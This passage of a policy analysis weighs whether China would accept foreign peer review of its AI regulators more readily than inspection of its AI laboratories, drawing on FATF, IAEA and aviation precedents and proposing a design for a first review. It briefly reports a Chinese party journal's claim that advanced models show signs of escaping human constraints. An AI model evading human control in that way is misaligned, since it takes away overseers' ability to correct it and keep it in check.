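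The risk grows as reviewers get closer to the technology. A filing might describe how a company trained an unpublished model, and a foreign expert could carry that knowledge home. Tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems would be even harder to share, because the draft also restricts AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's most sensitive data and of powerful agents built for defence or core government work, though reviewers had little chance of seeing these systems anyway. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the aim is to keep core technology from leaving the country.

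Beijing could easily make an exception. A commerce ministry spokesperson said joint research and work on international standards would qualify for automatic licences, according to the news site ifeng. The ministry could add peer review to that list, or the two sides could agree in advance that reviewers would read sensitive files in China and take no copies.

China's laws on state secrets and data are probably a bigger obstacle than the export controls. They already apply, they cover government files as well as technology, and officials who share too much can face personal punishment. But in the audit dispute, China found a way around its secrecy concerns once it had enough reason to. The export controls would give officials one more legal reason to refuse a review but would not stop one that China's leaders had decided to accept.

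## Would China join AI peer review more readily than accept inspection?

China would probably let foreign experts review its AI regulators before it let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories. It has accepted similar reviews in other fields for years, and a review would put fewer secrets at risk than an inspection. But China could still refuse both. No government has yet offered it much in return for taking part, and the United States has not agreed to the same kind of review.

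### The argument from precedent

The argument that China's past makes AI peer review more plausible than inspection rests on four claims:

1. China has repeatedly let foreign experts assess how it regulates sensitive fields, and has usually let the public read their criticism.
2. China has been more selective about inspections, especially those that could lead to an accusation against the state.
3. A review of China's AI oversight would demand less of China than an inspection of its AI laboratories.
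4. The conditions under which China accepted earlier reviews also exist for AI, or governments could create them.

The claim about past reviews is well supported. FATF and the IAEA both found serious faults in Chinese regulation, IMF staff have criticised China's economic policies for two decades, and most of the three bodies' reports are public. However, all three had standards and staff before they reviewed China, so Beijing knew roughly what it was agreeing to, whereas governments would first have to create a review for AI.

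China has received about 700 inspections under the chemical weapons treaty alone, so it doesn't object to inspection in principle. It also opened its audit firms' files to American inspectors once its companies stood to lose their US listings.

Better evidence comes from fields where China has faced both review and inspection. At Copenhagen in 2009, the United States wanted to verify China's climate promises, and China bargained this down to consultations on its own reports. In nuclear energy, IAEA reviewers have examined how China regulates the whole civilian industry, while IAEA inspectors may visit only the facilities on a list that China draws up. Both cases suggest that China prefers review to inspection. But these are only two cases, and the IAEA has little need to inspect Chinese power stations.

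An AI review would require less access than an inspection. Reviewers would mostly read a regulator's files and watch its officials at work, whereas inspectors would need a company's own records and perhaps the model itself. But a review could be harder on the government. When American audit inspectors find fault with a Chinese accounting firm, Beijing can blame the firm. It could not shift the blame if reviewers found that the CAC had approved chatbots without checking the companies' test results. Some officials might therefore prefer an inspection of a company's files to a review of their own.

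The claim about conditions is the weakest. Whether it holds depends on what kind of review governments propose and what Beijing and Washington are willing to discuss.

### Proposals to review countries instead of companies

The most detailed plan for reviewing national AI regimes is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual AI projects. The organization would deal only with civilian AI, which the paper defines as all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence.

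Governments would first agree on minimum standards. Each country would write them into law and have a regulator apply them to its own companies. The organisation would then check whether the country had adopted the standards and could reliably enforce them, much as FATF rates both technical compliance and effectiveness.

Trager and colleagues suggested, as an illustration, that countries should license AI developers, large data centres and any model whose training takes more than about 10^24 calculations. A developer would have to tell its regulator about the training data, procedures and hardware before building the model. China's filing rules don't require this, because they apply only when a company offers a service to the public. The suggested threshold also looks low now, since China's draft export controls start at 10^26 calculations, a hundred times as many.

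Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on uncertified countries' AI, and might also refuse to sell them advanced chips. In the strictest version, a country could earn certification only by writing these trade restrictions into its own law. The penalties would then apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them, whereas with most treaties it is hard to get anyone to enforce the rules.

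The proposal borrows from aviation and shipping as well as from FATF. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each state supervises aviation and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but the US aviation regulator can ban airlines from countries that fall short. The International Maritime Organization audits states similarly, and foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from states that don't comply.

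China belongs to both organisations and helps enforce the aviation rules by recognising foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Beijing should therefore be familiar with the idea of certifying countries. But every government wants aircraft to land safely, whereas the major powers' interests in AI partly conflict, as Trager and colleagues acknowledged. They expected some countries to see the organisation as a chance to learn about the most advanced companies in rival states.

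That is the main reason they wanted national regulators, not international officials, to deal with companies. The regulator would act as a "firewall", so foreign assessors would learn how the regulator worked without seeing the algorithms it had examined. Some secrets could still leak, because writing good standards may require knowledge of the latest training methods. They suggested that a country could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, as governments sometimes give the IAEA intelligence without revealing its source.

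They also cited evidence that such systems improve compliance. In 2022, 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's Recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But the figure covers only compliance with the rules, and they admitted that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. China faces the same uncertainty, as it has rewritten many of its laws but does not yet know how FATF will rate the results.

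Certification of this kind would be much harsher than an IAEA review or an IMF consultation. Beijing would probably see it as a way to shut Chinese AI out of foreign markets, especially if Western governments wrote the standards and invited China later. China did join FATF 18 years after a group of rich countries founded it, but China was weaker then and had more to gain from membership. Dropping the trade penalties would make the plan more acceptable to Beijing but also remove the main reason to join.

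Several later proposals include more intrusive checks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the models, the developers' security and their governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes would have the authority to pause development. The governance audits would be fairly close to peer review, but China has never given foreign reviewers anything like the authority to pause development.

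In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement that goes further. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and carries out inspections.

A strong argument for inspection is that a country could have a competent regulator and still let one laboratory train a dangerous model in secret, and a review of the regulator might never uncover it. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an inspection body modelled on the IAEA. Trager and colleagues replied that the IAEA's model might not transfer well, because under the Non-Proliferation Treaty its inspectors verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The IAEA also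 refers violations to the UN Security Council, a slow and political process in which both countries have a veto.

Some Chinese scientists have supported work on verification. Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist, signed a 2024 statement from a meeting of Chinese and Western experts in Venice. The statement called for research into methods that would let governments check developers' safety claims and might later let them check one another's. The signatories were not speaking for their governments, though.

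### What China has said about international oversight

China's government wants international AI rules that respect national sovereignty. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, said that countries supplying AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and laws. It also supported talks within the UN framework on an international AI body and called for a risk-based testing system. A Chinese action plan of July 2025 also proposed sharing information about AI risks and good practice in managing them.

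China has promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization more than any other new international body. It proposed the organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Most signatories were African or Asian, but Russia, Brazil and Serbia also signed, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia as signatories. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures brought the total to at least 34.

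The United States has not joined, so the organisation could not offer China a review alongside its main rival. Western governments might also distrust any assessment of China by a body headquartered in Shanghai.

The agreement makes the organisation an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to a summary by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. The summary does not list reviewing members' regulation as a main function. A later review could measure countries against harmonised standards, but compatibility standards are of little use for judging how a regulator handles severe risks.

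Other Chinese texts take similar positions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a global system centred on the UN. TRT World reported that a Chinese document on international security called for an AI governance framework under the UN and for people to keep meaningful control over weapons.

Chinese warnings about severe AI risks have become stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it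 easier for officials to ask for help with these risks, but it doesn't commit them to letting foreigners judge how well China manages them.

These texts appear neither to accept nor to reject outside review of China's AI oversight. Their emphasis on sovereignty would not rule it out, since the Paris climate agreement also promises to respect sovereignty and still has experts review China's reports. But that emphasis suggests Beijing would insist on consenting to the review and helping to write the terms. Inspection would be harder to reconcile with these texts. In nuclear disarmament, China wants verification only under specific treaties, and no such treaty exists for AI.

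### Where talks with the United States stand

The US government has openly opposed global AI regulation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Donald Trump repeated the objection at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

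Washington is more willing to deal with Beijing directly. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

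By the end of Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A joint review would need much closer agreement on wording.

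The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway". Trump, however, said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

The plan closest to peer review came from Bessent on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. If officials explained their testing to foreign counterparts, that would be a small part of a review, though nobody would assess their answers.

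It is unclear how much has happened since. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December neither appeared to have published an account of the talks due that month.

Reports of the Shenzhen summit also differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) suggests a broad agreement on safety, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent, on his return, described a narrower agreement between the leaders that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. His account is probably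 closer to what the leaders discussed, but he didn't explain how either country would check that the other kept its word.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting, because they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

### How review and inspection compare

China's earlier peer reviews suggest that five conditions made it more likely to take part. An AI peer review would meet more of these conditions than an inspection would.

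| Condition | Peer review of AI regulators | Inspection of AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| China wants something that depends on it | Not met: no market or organisation requires a review | Not met: Washington has offered no chips or trade concessions in return |
| Other major powers face the same process | Uncertain: the US plans to compare testing methods but has not agreed to a review | Unlikely: American companies would have to admit Chinese inspectors |
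| It does not threaten a formal finding against China | Met, if the report gives advice and not a verdict | Not met: an inspector could find that a declaration was false |
| A Chinese agency stands to gain | Probably met: a CAC official has admitted gaps in testing and coordination | Mostly not met: regulators might learn something, but laboratories would risk their secrets |
| The most sensitive matters stay outside | Mostly met: the scope could exclude military AI and political content | Hard to meet: a laboratory may keep public models, secret methods and government work on the same systems |

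The table suggests that China would find review easier to accept than inspection, but it doesn't show that China would agree to a review. Neither option offers China anything it clearly wants. This is a serious problem because what China stood to lose by refusing best explains which inspections it has accepted, and it would currently lose almost nothing by refusing an AI review.

The comparison is also slightly biased against inspection, because the conditions come from reviews that China accepted. The 2022 audit agreement met few of them, but China signed it to protect its companies' American listings. A strong enough incentive can evidently make up for several missing conditions, as it would for AI inspections.

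### Objections to AI peer review

Governments have not agreed on a standard for overseeing advanced AI. Without one, Chinese officials could, with some justification, dismiss criticism of their AI rules as foreign opinion.

A first review could get around this by asking whether each regulator does what its own country's rules require. That would let a country with weak rules do well, so the two sides would also need to agree on a few common questions, such as how a regulator learns of a serious incident and whether it can stop a model's release. The resulting standard would be limited, but enough for a first review. The exchange on testing that Bessent described would be a good place to draft the questions.

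The objection that China loses nothing by staying out is harder to answer. China invited the IAEA even though nobody threatened it with penalties for not doing so. But China's nuclear regulator was short of staff and experience, while its AI companies are among the world's strongest, so its officials may feel less need for foreign advice.

Chinese developers might want a good independent review to reassure foreign customers, since Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers use them. Chinese banks had a similar commercial interest in FATF membership in 2007. The developers' incentive is weaker, because a bank needs a licence to open abroad, whereas anyone can download an open Chinese model without asking a regulator.

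Access to American chips would be a more valuable reward, but Washington shows no sign of offering it. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including those on data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. Access may also matter less to Beijing than it seems. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of the H200 chips they can still buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own.

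China has let the IAEA review its civilian nuclear sector, even though nuclear technology is just as sensitive as AI. This weakens another possible objection, that AI is much closer to military power than banking supervision is. Leaving out defence is also normal. The European Union's AI Act exempts purely military systems, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence from its comparison because governments often do not publish those rules, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

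The nuclear comparison is imperfect. Reviewers can visit a power station without learning about warheads, which are made elsewhere, but the armed forces may use the same AI model that a company sells to the public. China would probably still agree to discuss how it regulates the public version, though it might withhold more files than the nuclear regulator did.

Washington may refuse to let Chinese experts review American oversight. It might fear espionage, and Trump could portray a review as the kind of international control he opposes. It is also unclear whom the reviewers would visit, because the United States has no federal agency that registers AI services before launch as the CAC does. If the United States refused, Beijing could reasonably ask why only China should be reviewed.

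China could start by exchanging reviews with the European Union rather than the United States, since the EU has rules for the most capable general-purpose models and an AI Office to enforce them. The United States could send an observer, as Japan did to the 2025 nuclear mission. This would only partly satisfy Beijing's wish for reciprocity, since its main rival would not be taking the same risk.

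Finally, a review of regulators reveals little about the models themselves. A regulator could be reviewed favorably even if a laboratory was hiding a dangerous result from it, and choosing the questions more carefully would not solve this. Companies release many Chinese models openly, so outsiders can already test them. But outsiders do not know how companies handle unreleased models or whether anyone in government would notice a problem. Reviewers could find out whether the government would notice, but only inspection or reliable technical monitoring could confirm what the companies do.

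### Would review lead to inspection or replace it?

People who favour inspection may hope that peer review will gradually make China more comfortable with outsiders. The nuclear field offers some support for this, as the IAEA began with China's regulator and later examined individual plants. China's climate reporting has also come under closer examination since 2009.

An invited review did not turn into a right of entry in any of these cases. FATF has evaluated China for almost 20 years without gaining any power to inspect a bank's records. American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit files because of pressure from Congress, not because China had grown used to milder reviews. China accepted routine chemical inspections by joining a treaty that it knew required them.

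Review can also become a substitute for inspection, as it did for climate promises at Copenhagen. If another government asked for access to an AI laboratory, Beijing could point to a favourable review instead. It might report the findings selectively, as state media have done with nuclear safety.

Trager and colleagues described one way review could lead to inspection. The organisation they proposed would offer to monitor companies directly for countries that could not do so themselves, and some governments might make such monitoring a condition of trade. They warned that imposing it from abroad would be controversial. China can monitor its own companies, so it would not need the service and would accept it only under pressure.

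An AI review is more likely to replace inspection than to lead to it. That would matter a great deal if inspection were achievable, but at present it isn't. Governments could limit the risk by stating in the terms of reference that a review does not verify any company's conduct and cannot satisfy a later duty to admit inspectors. Reviewers could also recommend that regulators keep better records of training runs and safety tests, which would make inspection easier if governments ever agreed to it.

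### What a first review could look like

A first review should be small and voluntary. The design below takes most of its parts from arrangements that China has already accepted.

| Part | Suggested design | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | China and another AI power, such as the EU, review each other within a year | FATF members supply experts to evaluate one another |
| Scope | How regulators check companies' tests for severe risks, leaving out military AI and political content | IAEA reviews of civilian nuclear regulation |
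| Team | About 12 experts from at least six countries, with a leader whom both sides accept | IAEA missions |
| Evidence | A self-assessment, about 30 filings chosen by the reviewers, and private meetings with companies | FATF's private meetings; American audit inspectors' choice of files |
| Report | Recommendations, suggestions and good practices, without ratings | IAEA reports |
| Reply | The government's objections printed beside the findings | IMF staff reports |
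| Publication | A date agreed before the visit, with sensitive details in a confidential annex | FATF's publication of every evaluation |
| Follow-up | A second visit after about three years | The IAEA's return to China in 2016 |

The choice of filings would matter most. If Chinese officials picked them, reviewers would see the system at its best. Reviewers should choose from a numbered list of filings, including some that the CAC rejected, and read them in Beijing without taking copies. Officials could first remove company names and confidential training details. Thirty filings would be too few to estimate how often the regulator makes mistakes, but enough to show whether its staff ask companies follow-up questions or accept their figures unchecked.

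Reviewers with this narrow scope might find few relevant checks to examine, because China's filing standard has no specific test for biological weapons or loss of control. If so, they should report that absence and ask how the regulator would learn that a model had failed such a test. They should also cover models that companies use only internally, which Chinese rules barely address.

The report should state which findings rest on documents and which on what officials told the team. A short note on each number's source would help readers notice discrepancies like those in the IAEA's staffing figures.

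China would probably resist a fixed publication date more than any other part of the design. An automatic date would prevent a delay like the one over the 2025 nuclear review, although China might then ask reviewers to soften the text. A compromise would be to publish the main findings and China's reply within three months and let both sides negotiate the rest.

Choosing a host could be just as contentious. Beijing would probably prefer its new organisation in Shanghai or the UN, while the EU might prefer the international network of AI safety institutes. A temporary secretariat in a country that works with both sides, such as Singapore, would avoid a long argument about institutions. It would also be easy to close if the first pair of reviews failed.

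If even this proved too ambitious, the two sides could begin with incident reporting. China and the United States have already agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, so both need a way for companies to report them to their governments. Reviewers could trace one past incident in each country from the company's first report to the regulator's response. This would take days instead of weeks and involve few technical secrets.
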